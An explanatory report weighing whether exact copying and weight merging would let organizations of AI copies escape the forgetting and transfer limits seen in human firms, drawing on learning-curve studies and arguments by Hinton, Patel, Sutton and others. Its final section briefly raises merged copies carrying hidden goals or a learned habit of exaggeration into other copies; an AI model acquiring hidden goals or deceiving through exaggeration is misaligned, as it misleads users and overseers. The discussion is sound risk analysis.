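# Whether perfect copying and weight sharing free AI from the limits of organizational learning

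## What limits learning in organizations, and how AI systems store what they learn

Organizational learning is the improvement a firm makes by doing its work. A shipyard, for example, builds its fiftieth ship in fewer hours than its fifth. Firms also lose part of what they learn, because experience fades, people leave, and what one unit knows often doesn't reach others. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that a computer can copy exactly. Some writers, including the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, conclude that an organization made of AI copies would escape these losses. This report examines whether it would, or whether the same limits would return in another form.

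### How firms lose what they learn

Researchers measure this kind of learning with a curve that goes back to aircraft factories. As Benkard recounts in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that the labor, materials and overhead in each airplane fell as a factory built more of them. Engineers used his estimates to form a rule of thumb that every doubling of past output cuts the inputs per plane by 20 percent. The curve is $L_i = A E_i^{\theta}$, where $L_i$ is the labor that goes into unit $i$, $A$ is a constant, $E_i$ is the firm's experience and $\theta$ is a negative number that sets how steeply the curve falls. The traditional version measures experience as the total number of units the firm has ever built. That total never goes down, so the firm cannot forget in this model.

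Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, dropped that assumption. They used production data from several American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War, and allowed the knowledge from past output to decline over time. They found that it declined quickly and that cumulative output significantly overstated how much of the learning lasted.

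Later research casts doubt on the shipyard result. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) rebuilt the data from primary sources in the National Archives, which let him control for changes in the mix of ships. His estimated rates of forgetting were far lower than the earlier ones, and he thinks the true rate may well be zero. The amount of learning in these yards is also uncertain. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of it changed when he included capital investment, and that part of the measured productivity gain came from lower quality.

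The evidence from aircraft production is firmer. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984 and gave Benkard the direct labor hours for each one. Hours per plane fell along a classic learning curve until unit 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first plane had needed. Then they rose, even though cumulative output, the traditional measure of experience, kept growing. Annual output had varied between 4 and 42 planes as the airline business boomed and slumped.

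Benkard replaced the running total with a stock that leaks. Each month the firm keeps a fraction $\delta$ of its experience and adds the planes it has just finished:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

Letting $\delta$ fall below 1 added one parameter to the model and cut the sum of squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9. He also tried a 1977 strike, economies of scale and the cost of changing the production rate as explanations, but none improved the fit as much. He estimated $\delta$ at 0.96 a month. Since $0.96^{12}$ is 0.61, only 61 percent of the experience the firm holds at the start of January is left at the end of December. At a steady 19.8 planes a year, or 1.65 a month, which was the program's average, the stock of experience levels off at about 41 planes' worth ($1.65 / 0.04$), however many planes the firm has built.

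Benkard's data cannot distinguish between skills that workers forgot and skills that the company lost when workers left. Lockheed's union contract added to the problem by letting senior employees claim better jobs as they opened up and displace junior employees in a layoff, so a single opening might move ten people into work that was new to them. The Minneapolis Fed's *is forgetting a problem* describes work by Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had analyzed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They asked whether workers forget at all when a production line slows down, or whether other disruptions raise the cost.

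Experience with the same planes also transferred only partly to a new variant. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, in the same plants as the original. Benkard estimates that only about 70 percent of the production tasks carried over, and that the first plane of the new type took about 25 percent more labor than another plane of the old type would have. This increase did not depend on workers quitting or forgetting what they had learned.

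Knowledge can spread even less easily between separate units. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The stores were franchises of one corporation but had ten different owners. Unit costs fell as stores gained experience, but the knowledge depreciated rapidly. It passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners. Since every store belonged to the same chain, product differences are unlikely to explain this. Communication channels between people who work for the same owner seem to matter more.

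López and Suñé point out in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that neither the classic shipyard study nor the pizza study established a significant link between turnover and lost productivity, although high turnover is an obvious possible cause of rapid forgetting in a pizza store. They studied a line of up to ten workers who cut salted codfish with mechanical saws, using records from 225 shifts. The firm took on temporary workers for the seasonal peak, while equipment, layout, supervisors and products stayed the same. Productivity declined as the newcomers, who were slow and afraid of the saw, lowered the average experience on the line. Turnover can therefore reduce productivity by diluting experience, even when no veteran leaves. The study covers only one manual task in one company, so it would be rash to infer a general rate from it.

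Firms have trouble spreading even knowledge that they already have and value. Szulanski (1996) mentions in *Exploring Internal Stickiness* that he often found performance gaps of two to one between otherwise comparable units of the same firm, and gaps as large as ten to one. He collected 271 observations of 122 attempts to transfer a best practice inside eight companies. In his account, a transfer starts with the decision to copy a practice and continues with the exchange of people and resources. The receiving unit then resolves unexpected problems, and the transfer ends when the practice has become routine. He measured difficulty by the number of problems that the firm had no standard way to handle.

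Szulanski found three barriers to transferring a practice between units that were larger than the motives managers tended to blame, such as hoarding knowledge or rejecting ideas from elsewhere. The recipient often lacked "absorptive capacity", the prior knowledge needed to recognize and use something new. The relationship between the two units was often arduous, which matters when a transfer takes many separate conversations. And there was "causal ambiguity", meaning that nobody could say exactly why the practice worked. Copying a working system exactly avoids part of the problem of causal ambiguity, since one can duplicate a thing without understanding it. But Szulanski notes that ambiguity can also come from poorly understood features of the new setting, which duplication does not address.

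### What firms already manage to keep

Evidence from a car plant suggests that a firm can keep much of its knowledge when employees leave. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied detailed records from a major manufacturer's assembly plant. They found that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge.

Average defects per car at the plant fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks, according to Chicago Booth's account of the study, and over the longer run each tenfold increase in cumulative output halved the defect rate. A second shift started seven weeks in, after its workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week. NBER's *Learning by Doing* reports that the second shift started with average defect rates below those of the first. If the learning had been stored in the first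 shift's workers, the second shift should have started near the beginning of the learning curve. Absenteeism also raised defects only a little. Levitt and his co-authors connect the result with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. With those systems, when someone found a fault, the fix could become part of how the plant ran.

AI copies should therefore be compared with a well-run firm whose routines, records and equipment already hold much of what its people have learned. Starting every copy with the same knowledge is a smaller advantage over such a firm than over a workshop that trains every recruit from nothing. In a plant where a new shift starts at least as well as the old one after a week of watching, for example, much of the knowledge already passes to new workers. The benefit of copying should be measured by how much of the knowledge that such a firm still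 loses would be kept.

### Where an AI system keeps what it knows

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a large web of simple units in which each connection has a number called a weight. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network gives useful output. What the model has learned is spread across the weights, with no separate slot for each fact. People who say a model "knows" something usually mean that its weights hold that information.

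A running copy of the model also has a context, which consists of the instructions, documents and conversation available to it while it works. A coding assistant that has just read a company's style guide will follow it because the guide is in its context, but its weights haven't changed. Contexts have become long, though they are still finite. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in early 2026, puts the largest at one to two million tokens (word fragments), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. When a session ends, its context does not carry over to the copy's next session.

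A system can carry information over by writing it down. Text memory consists of notes, skills or records that an agent (a model that takes actions over many steps) saves outside the network and later reads back into its context. For example, Claude appears to remember a returning user because the product stores information from earlier chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed.

An exact copy of an AI model is another running instance with the same weights. Making one takes no training, only storage and a machine to run it on. Copies can still produce different work, because models normally choose each token with some randomness. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) ran sixteen attempts at each task in parallel, with the same weights and the same context, and scored the fraction that succeeded.

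Copying a model's weights leaves out what an instance has learned on the job, which is the more important point for organizational learning. Suppose one instance works out on Tuesday that a customer's database stores dates in an odd format. That discovery is stored in its context, or in a note if it wrote one. A fresh copy of the weights on Wednesday does not include it. An engineer could copy the context too, but this would produce a second worker halfway through the same job rather than combine what two workers learned in different jobs. Copying spreads what training has already put into the weights, and adding new experience to them takes a further step.

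### Why the weights usually stand still

In principle the step could be automatic, with each copy adjusting its weights as it works. Researchers call this continual learning. For most deployed models, developers instead adjust the weights in large batches before release and then leave them fixed, so a user who corrects a chatbot does not change its weights.

One reason is that networks tend to lose old skills abruptly when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is control. Transformer observes that if every conversation could alter a model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones would probably gradually undo its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that the results of a model's safety tests may no longer hold if it keeps learning afterward.

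Developers can update a model with less computing than a full retraining takes. They can continue training on new material with old material mixed in, so that the model forgets less. Or they can freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of it. The usual kind, LoRA, takes up about as much storage as a short phone video. Transformer describes LoRA as good for small updates but unfit for large changes of skill.

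By November 2026 this had started to shift, mostly in research. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite recent systems that update a deployed agent's weights from its own experience, but they say developers still apply the main training methods involved, reinforcement learning and self-distillation, mainly before deployment. Their experiment helps test what weight changes would add. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks from four environments: repairs to one code repository, jobs in one suite of apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one database. The tasks within an environment shared hidden structure, so an agent could use what it learned from earlier ones. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it.

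Without any memory, the model solved 28.8 percent. Replaying its own earlier attempts in the context, with the weights frozen, raised that to 49.4 percent. Adding weight updates through an adapter gave the best result, 51.6 percent. Most of the gain came from the context, but having a record of past attempts also made agents look things up less often and frequently skip checks that the new task required. Training the weights with reinforcement learning helped restore those checks.

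The gap between the two methods is limited evidence, because it was measured on a nine-billion-parameter model and the longest stream had 44 tasks, which a company's agents might go through in a morning. The general trade-off between storing lessons in context and storing them in weights is likely to hold even if the figures change. An agent can use a new entry in its context on the next task, but context space is limited, and the model uses computation every time it reads the entry. Weights hold a lesson without taking up that space, but updating them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at another, which is called interference.

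### Four ways to pool what copies learn

If a thousand copies work on a thousand different jobs, their owner can try to combine what they learn in four ways, which differ in what passes between the copies.

Averaging weight changes starts with all copies on the same weights $W$. Each of the $K$ copies trains for a while on its own experience, which changes its weights by some amount $\Delta_k$. A central server collects the changes and computes

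$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

Every copy then replaces its weights with $W_{\text{new}}$, and the cycle repeats. The copies only have to send the numbers, so the raw records of each job can stay where they are. Frequent rounds also keep the copies from becoming very different from each other.

Model merging uses similar arithmetic after training is finished. Developers train several versions separately, perhaps one on legal work and one on medical work, and then combine them once, either by a plain average or by a rule that gives some weights more influence. They hope to turn two specialist models into one generalist without further training. Strictly, "weight sharing" refers to these two methods, which transfer what one copy has learned to another as numbers, without anyone putting it into words.

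In pooled training, the copies instead send records of their attempts, results and corrections to the developer, which trains a single model on the whole collection and distributes the new weights to every copy. The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues includes a small-scale example. Sixteen parallel attempts at the same task produced one update to one adapter, which pushed the model toward the attempts that had earned more than the group's average reward. Pooling was about as easy as it can be, because every attempt was at the same task. Distillation is a closely related method in which one model trains to reproduce the outputs of another. A student model can learn to do what several specialists do without access to the experience that made them specialists.

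A shared text memory doesn't change the weights. The copy that worked out the date format writes a note, and any other copy can read it a minute later. This is the fastest of the four methods and the least novel, since a firm's handbook works the same way. A reader still has to find the note, understand it and judge whether it applies. The case that AI systems differ deeply from human organizations therefore rests mostly on the methods that change weights.

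Each of these methods has an integration cost, which is everything the owner spends on collecting, checking, combining and releasing what separate copies have learned. Copying alone has almost no integration cost, so arguments that move from copying to pooling without distinguishing them can make pooling seem to have almost none either.

In Benkard's terms, the optimistic claim is that AI copies could hold $\delta$ at 1 and make experience spill over completely from each job to every other. The table shows what that would mean for each limit, but it omits the loss of variety in beliefs, which sharing might make worse. In James March's model of organizational learning, members who learn from one another too quickly lose that variety, and the organization learns less than it could have.

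| Limit in human organizations | Evidence | Claimed AI escape |
|---|---|---|
| Experience fades | Benkard: 61 percent survives a year in aircraft production. Thompson: little or no forgetting in the shipyards | Stored weights do not decay, so an unused skill stays intact |
| Turnover removes or dilutes experience | López and Suñé: productivity fell when temporary workers joined. Levitt and colleagues: workers did not retain most of a car plant's knowledge | A new copy starts with everything in the trained weights, and no copy takes knowledge away when it stops |
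| Units fail to learn from each other | Darr and colleagues: knowledge passed between pizza stores only under the same owner | Copies average their weight changes, or one model trains on the experience of all |
| Practices are hard to pass on | Szulanski: weak absorptive capacity, causal ambiguity and arduous relationships | The recipient is identical to the source, and the skill travels as weights without an explanation |
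| Experience is specific to one product | Benkard: about 70 percent of tasks carried over between two versions of one airliner | A merged or jointly trained model holds the lessons of every job at once |

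## The case that copying and merging remove the limits

The optimistic case is that copying would preserve what an organization has learned, because every new worker would start with all of it, and merging would spread what each copy then learned in its own job. Both claims predate today's language models. In 2010 Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that copied brain emulations (software versions of human minds) could form closely cooperating "superorganisms". The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed duplication and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

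### Hinton's argument from identical copies

Hinton came to his version of the argument after long believing that AI would get smarter by working more like a brain. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalls realizing that digital systems have "this thing that's much better than our brains". He means that many exact copies of a system can run and share what they learn.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a 2023 lecture abstract, Hinton compares digital computers with a low-power analog computer that learns, as a brain does, by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware. What the analog machine learned would work only on that machine and would be lost with it. A younger machine could learn by imitating the older one's outputs, but Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". Digital computers use more energy, but the same model can run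 on any suitable machine. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he adds that a digital model can survive the destruction of its hardware if its connection strengths are stored somewhere. If that is right, an AI organization need not lose knowledge through turnover.

Hinton proposes to spread knowledge by giving each of several thousand identical agents its own data to study, then combining the results "by averaging their weight changes". In a 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", and each would benefit from the experience of all the others. People have to share knowledge through words, and a sentence holds only about 100 bits. According to the summary *Geoffrey Hinton: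 How LLMs Actually Understand Language*, he concludes that "it's really no competition".

Hinton's evidence is that chatbots already know thousands of times more than any one person. Copying is part of the reason. During training, developers commonly split the data among many machines running the same model and average the weight changes after every small step. But as long as the copies start each step with identical weights, this is equivalent to training one model on larger batches. It shows that a single set of weights can absorb far more than a person can, and that copies make training fast enough to be practical. Copies that work for weeks at different firms before sharing anything are harder to merge, because their weights will have drifted apart.

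### What the bandwidth comparison measures

A trillion bits is ten billion times a hundred bits, while the Bristol abstract claims only that digital models are "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. These are round figures for a lecture audience, and the difference matters less than what the bits represent.

The number of bits sent sets an upper limit on what the receiver can learn from them. It doesn't measure how much the receiver does learn. Suppose a copy spends a day on one customer's support desk and reads 100,000 tokens of logs. If the model has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so the logs hold at most 1.7 million bits. An update to a trillion connections, at one bit each, is nearly 600,000 times as large. The extra bits can't contain anything more about the customer, because the copy computed the update from those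 logs and from weights that every other copy already had. In information theory this is the data processing inequality:

$$I(X;\Delta_k \mid W) \le I(X;D_k \mid W)$$

Here $X$ is what copy $k$ is learning about, $D_k$ is its data, $\Delta_k$ is its weight change, $W$ is the set of starting weights shared by all the copies, and $I$ is the amount of information that one variable gives about another. The owner could have sent the logs instead, which are a tiny fraction of the size. Sending the update saves computation, because the other copies don't have to train on the logs themselves, but it adds no knowledge.

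The comparison also understates how much a sentence can teach. "This customer writes the day before the month" fits well within Hinton's hundred bits, and it is all that a reader who already knows about dates needs. A trillion-bit update that taught the same lesson would be no better. People also teach with manuals, diagrams and apprenticeships, so a single sentence is a low benchmark for human teaching.

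Hinton's argument is stronger without the ratio. Some skills can't be put into words. In Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a biologist describes looking at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. She probably couldn't write down everything she looks for, and a trainee would need to study many slides to learn to do the same. A weight change could transfer such a skill between two identically built models without anyone having to explain it. That would avoid two of the barriers Szulanski found inside companies, where a practice can be hard to transfer because nobody can explain it or because the receiving unit lacks the background to absorb it.

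### Patel's automated firm

Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applies the idea to a whole company. He wrote the essay in January 2025 with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study AI and economic growth, and said he was only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work. In it, he supposes that AI can already do almost anything a person can, and asks what a firm would gain if all of its workers and managers were software.

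Copying could let Google run a million software engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated programmers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Since the firm pays for training once and spreads the cost over all the copies, it can teach them things that wouldn't be worth the cost for one employee, such as the details of every codebase the company uses. It can also copy a team that works well together and put it on a thousand projects. In Patel's example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. They review every product with the same judgment, and none pursues private aims at the company's expense.

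Merging addresses gaps in the executive's knowledge. The real Pichai sees filtered reports and dashboards. Patel imagines a central model, "mega-Sundar", that repeatedly sends out specialized copies and absorbs what they learn. He thinks it might learn from written summaries, from the internal number patterns that models compute as they process text, or from precise edits to the weights that insert a particular insight, so it wouldn't have to rely on plain averaging. Copies would exchange those internal patterns directly, so there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

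Patel then discusses why excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, a question raised by the essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern answers that companies vary and compete, as organisms do, but cannot reproduce, because nobody can copy their people or the culture those people form. A firm made of software could copy its staff, habits and institutional knowledge, and its owners could keep the versions that performed best. The pizza chain in the study by Darr and colleagues is about as close to cloning as human firms get, and even there knowledge didn't pass between stores with different owners.

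Patel also expects automated firms to grow much larger. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the cost of arranging every piece of work on the open market, so a firm that can coordinate work more cheaply can take on more of it. But Patel doesn't conclude that one firm will absorb the economy. He argues that internal plans can stop matching what customers want, and that profit and loss in a market provide a slower check that the firm can't bias. He also thinks conflicts of interest between shareholders and management would worsen, because the AI managers would know everything and the shareholders very little.

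Once a model as good as Jeff Dean exists, copying it needs no further invention and is limited only by the supply of computers. Merging, however, needs methods that Patel names without explaining how they would work, so a reader could accept all of his claims about hiring and still doubt mega-Sundar.

### One model that learns every job

In a later essay, written in June, Patel (2025) complained that language models were far from this picture because they don't improve with practice as his human editors do. He compared teaching one to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets a single attempt and then leaves written notes for the next. No set of notes would let the last student play well on the first try. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

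He expects abrupt effects once that happens, because models can "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". One copy learns accounting at a real firm while another learns video editing, and the combined model can do both. With enough copies, "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". Such a model might in effect become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. Patel's version of an "intelligence explosion" only requires the copies to do ordinary jobs and pool what they learn, whereas most accounts have AI systems designing better AI systems.

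Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this might be slow if efficient learning takes a lot of computation. He put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If models could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners, using the same computation as a brain, they would already be vastly superhuman. Greenblatt infers that they either learn less from each experience or use more computation to learn from it.

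Patel made the merging argument to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. People sometimes misattribute the argument to Sutskever when they cite the interview. Sutskever said that a superintelligence should be something like a very able fifteen-year-old who goes out and learns to be a programmer or a doctor. He agreed when Patel described it as a mind that can learn any job and joins an organization as a human worker would. Patel added that the copies could combine what they learned, which humans can't do, and asked whether broad deployment would then cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever answered that rapid economic growth was likely but its speed was hard to predict, since "the world is just really big and there's a lot of stuff". When Patel returned to merging a few minutes later and said it ought to be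 physically possible, Sutskever talked about releasing AI gradually. In the transcript, Sutskever supports the idea of learning on the job but doesn't claim that merging will work.

Patel has since become more specific. In December 2025 he passed on a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that specialized agents might do different jobs and send what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it by distillation in batches. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which Patel wrote in August 2026, distinguishes updating the weights that serve one user from combining many such versions into the main model. He acknowledged that combining them "may be technically more challenging", but he expects researchers to solve the problem eventually.

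Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues have also proposed a collective without a center, in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper described by Loughborough University. Many separate AI units would each keep learning and share useful knowledge with one another. A unit that detects a cyberattack could alert the rest, much as an immune system spreads its response. The units would keep their own objectives, which Soltoggio thinks would reduce the risk of a few large systems dominating. Like Patel, he values shared learning, but the units in his collective would not be interchangeable copies.

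### The premises of the argument

Written out, the full argument needs something like the following premises:

1. Developers can copy a capable model exactly and cheaply, including the skills that nobody can explain.
2. A copy can learn lastingly from its work, about as well as a good employee does.
3. Developers can combine what separate copies have learned into one model without losing much of it.
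4. What a copy learns in one job helps in other jobs, or at least does no harm there.
5. The combined model keeps its old lessons as it takes in new ones.
6. Copies that work together understand each other almost perfectly.
7. Rapid sharing leaves enough variety in the population for it to keep finding new ideas.
8. Collecting, checking, combining and releasing the lessons costs less than they are worth.

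If all eight premises hold, an organization made of copies escapes most of the limits that Benkard, Szulanski and others measured in human firms. A weaker conclusion needs fewer premises. Exact copying is already routine, and it lets a firm add a thousand workers without diluting the skill in the trained weights. That would have helped the fish-processing line where productivity fell when inexperienced temporary workers joined. But copying the weights wouldn't transfer anything the firm learned after the last training run.

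People in the field argue more openly about lasting learning on the job than about the other premises, mostly over when it will arrive. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the magazine that a system would have to gather its own training data, work out what problem it was solving and add new knowledge without overwriting the old, and that nobody had demonstrated this. Patel's August 2026 essay still treats continual learning as a future development.

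Proponents give their other premises less attention. Patel bases his case for variety mainly on population size. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he says that larger and better-connected populations produce more innovations, and an AI firm could have millions of workers in constant contact. By August 2026 he was also predicting that AI minds would become more diverse as they learned from different experiences. That would add variety, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay's claim that communication is nearly perfect because sender and receiver are the same. If experience makes copies different, they may need to translate for each other, and their weights will be harder to combine. A firm could try to get both benefits by letting copies diverge and then merging them, but it would have to choose how long to wait.

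### Retraining each generation instead of merging

A more modest version of the argument relies on pooled training instead of live merging. Developers already replace their models every few months. If they train each new model on the experience of the previous model's copies, knowledge can accumulate even though no copy's weights change while it is working.

A reader made this case in the comments under Liron Shapira's interview with Steven Byrnes in early 2026. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who doubts that language models can learn in the open-ended way that people do. The reader granted that a model can't learn over a lifetime as a person can, but pointed out that humanity progressed over millennia because each generation learned what it could and gave the next a better start, not because lifetimes grew longer. The reader then imagined a million copies of a future model, "Opus 9", each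 gathering a week of experience, and its developer using the records to train Opus 10 a month later. A million weeks is about 19,000 years, and the reader asked whether the lack of continual learning would still hold anything back with that much experience to train on.

Byrnes replied that it makes little difference whether the records train a new model or adjust the old one, and that he doesn't expect either to work. He argued that training a model on its own output doesn't make it smarter and only makes its answers less varied. The model might do a little better if it thought for a while, wrote up its conclusions and trained only on those. But some conclusions would be wrong, and training would entrench those errors. The next round would build on them, and over time the model would get "dumber and dumber".

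Another commenter corrected part of this. If a model writes a very large number of texts and then trains on all of them, it shouldn't change at all, because it already predicts its own writing as well as anything can. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right] = 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model writes text $x$, and the expression in brackets is the direction in which training on $x$ pushes the weights. Averaged over everything the model might write, the pushes cancel. Byrnes accepted this for texts sampled at the model's own probabilities. The loss of variety he had described occurs when the sampling favors likely words, and the training then repeats many times.

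The retraining argument therefore needs something outside the model to affect which texts it trains on, because the pushes then stop canceling. If each text gets a score $r(x)$, for instance 1 when a program passes its tests and 0 when it fails, the average becomes $\mathbb{E}[r(x)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)]$, which is generally not zero and pushes the model toward texts that score higher. Customers' corrections and experimental results also bring in outside information. A commenter made a similar point in reply to Byrnes, saying that agents doing real work would gather new data and have people review it, and that developers should train on the polished results, just as a school gives children textbooks rather than the lab notebooks of a million graduate students.

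Byrnes's worry therefore depends on the kind of work. It has less force in programming, where tests catch many errors before they reach the training data. In corporate strategy, a bad decision may take years to show and a bad result has many possible causes, so a developer could easily train the next model on a million mistakes stated with confidence. The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied kept its lessons partly because it measured defects closely, and pooled training needs some equivalent of those measurements. Byrnes says in the interview that a million cooperating human-level AIs would already amount to a superintelligence, but he expects them to come from a different kind of AI.

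Developers also don't have to wait for a new generation of models before retraining. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, has them adding a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real jobs, according to a co-author's comment on Patel's June essay. A commenter on Patel's December essay argued that a collective can make up for slow learners. Suppose an AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to master a task. Ten thousand copies gathering that experience in parallel would master it in a tenth of the time a person takes. This works only for tasks that many copies can attempt separately. The commenter gives winning a war as an exception, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Patel expects diminishing returns from adding more copies even in ordinary jobs.

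In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that AI needs any of this to keep advancing. He agrees that language models won't learn as people do, but thinks Patel is wrong to hold them to a human standard. He argues that models already pick up subtle context very quickly, and that ChatGPT's memory feature has become much better. If developers keep scaling up their systems, he says, they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Patel objects that written summaries lose too much outside fields like programming, which consist largely of text. Patel describes a loss even in programming, when Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, undid an improvement they had worked out together because the reason for it had dropped out of the summary when the session was compressed.

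Even if Lambert is right about how useful AI will become, that wouldn't strengthen the case for merging. Until the next training run, the lessons a copy learns under his approach stay in its context and notes, and other copies would have to get them by reading, as employees do.

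## The case that the limits return in a new form

Even if AI copies come to learn on the job as well as good employees, pooling what they learn could help less than expected. A lesson from one customer may be useless to the next, or it may damage the model that learns it. It may repeat what many other copies have already found, or make the model harder to change when conditions change. Most people who raise these objections, including Patel, accept that exact copying is valuable.

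### Knowledge of one time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 against having a central board run an economy by setting prices and production targets. His reason, quoted by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, was that the board would need "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which nobody could gather and transfer in time. A shopkeeper may know, for instance, that a truck is about to make a half-empty journey. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and writes that this implies even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with it.

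Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument, because much local knowledge now ends up in databases and model weights that a firm can store centrally and copy. In their model, a firm has a headquarters and several local managers, like a chain with a manager at each café. A café produces nothing without knowledge of its neighborhood, which the manager must work to acquire. If she can't transfer that knowledge, the chain as a whole does better when she owns the café, because she then has more to gain from learning. If headquarters can acquire the knowledge too, it can own everything and coordinate the cafés.

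Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and $\alpha$ the share of the uncoordinated return that she could earn without headquarters. There are $N$ similar cafés, and headquarters can process information about only $K$ of them. Central ownership is then certain to produce more than local ownership if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

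With 100 cafés and $\alpha = 0.2$, $\lambda$ must exceed 6 if headquarters can follow only 20 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can follow all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise $K$, so they predict larger firms and less authority for local managers.

They find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. In both companies the important local facts were sales and customer traffic, which are easy to count. These cases are weaker evidence about facts that nobody counts, such as which client expects a phone call before the invoice arrives.

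Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give exceptions. Machine learning systems can fail in rare situations, and some people's tastes are too unusual to predict. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself, because signals to and from Earth take minutes to arrive. Making decisions locally may also work better in turbulent periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

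Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the knowledge could also flow outward. A franchise's headquarters has skills in marketing and supply chains that are hard to explain, while many local decisions already follow a written manual. A restaurant owner whose AI had those skills might not need the headquarters. A reader of the Cosmos Institute blog thinks that society won't become totally planned, for reasons like Hayek's, but that it could still become far more centralized than it is today.

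This debate is about who should make decisions, but pooling what copies learn also requires that a lesson from one café improve decisions at another. A headquarters could know everything about a million customers, yet nothing it knew about one would help with the rest. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), makes a related point in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He says that people become useful at work by encountering "their particular part of the world", and that the world is too big for anyone to teach all of it in advance.

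Time matters as well as place. A note in a shared database could tell other copies about the half-empty truck before it leaves. Training a model on that news a month later would at most give it a better sense of when trucks run half empty. Hayek's argument therefore has little force against copying, because a firm can put a copy at every site and let it decide there. It is a much stronger objection to the hope that merging those copies would produce one mind that is better at every job.

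### What a central model might absorb

Sutton expects copying to save a huge amount of learning, but he is less sure that the original can take in what a copy learns later. An AI with spare computing power might send a copy to study something on the other side of the planet, but the copy might change so much that the original couldn't reabsorb it.

He worries more about successful reabsorption. After seeing a video of Patel's in which many copies report to a central master, he warned that "you can lose your mind this way". What a copy brings back could contain viruses or hidden goals that change the mind that absorbs them. He expects this kind of corruption to become a big concern.

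The danger is greatest when the receiver can't inspect what it absorbs. An employee can disagree with a colleague's memo, but a weight change alters the model's judgment directly, and nobody can predict all its effects by reading a billion numbers. Weight sharing is attractive because it can transfer a skill without an explanation, but that leaves a reviewer without the explanation they would have checked. Harm can also occur without an attacker. A copy that spends a month with a sales team might learn that exaggeration wins customers, and its developer might then merge that habit into the copies that write audits.

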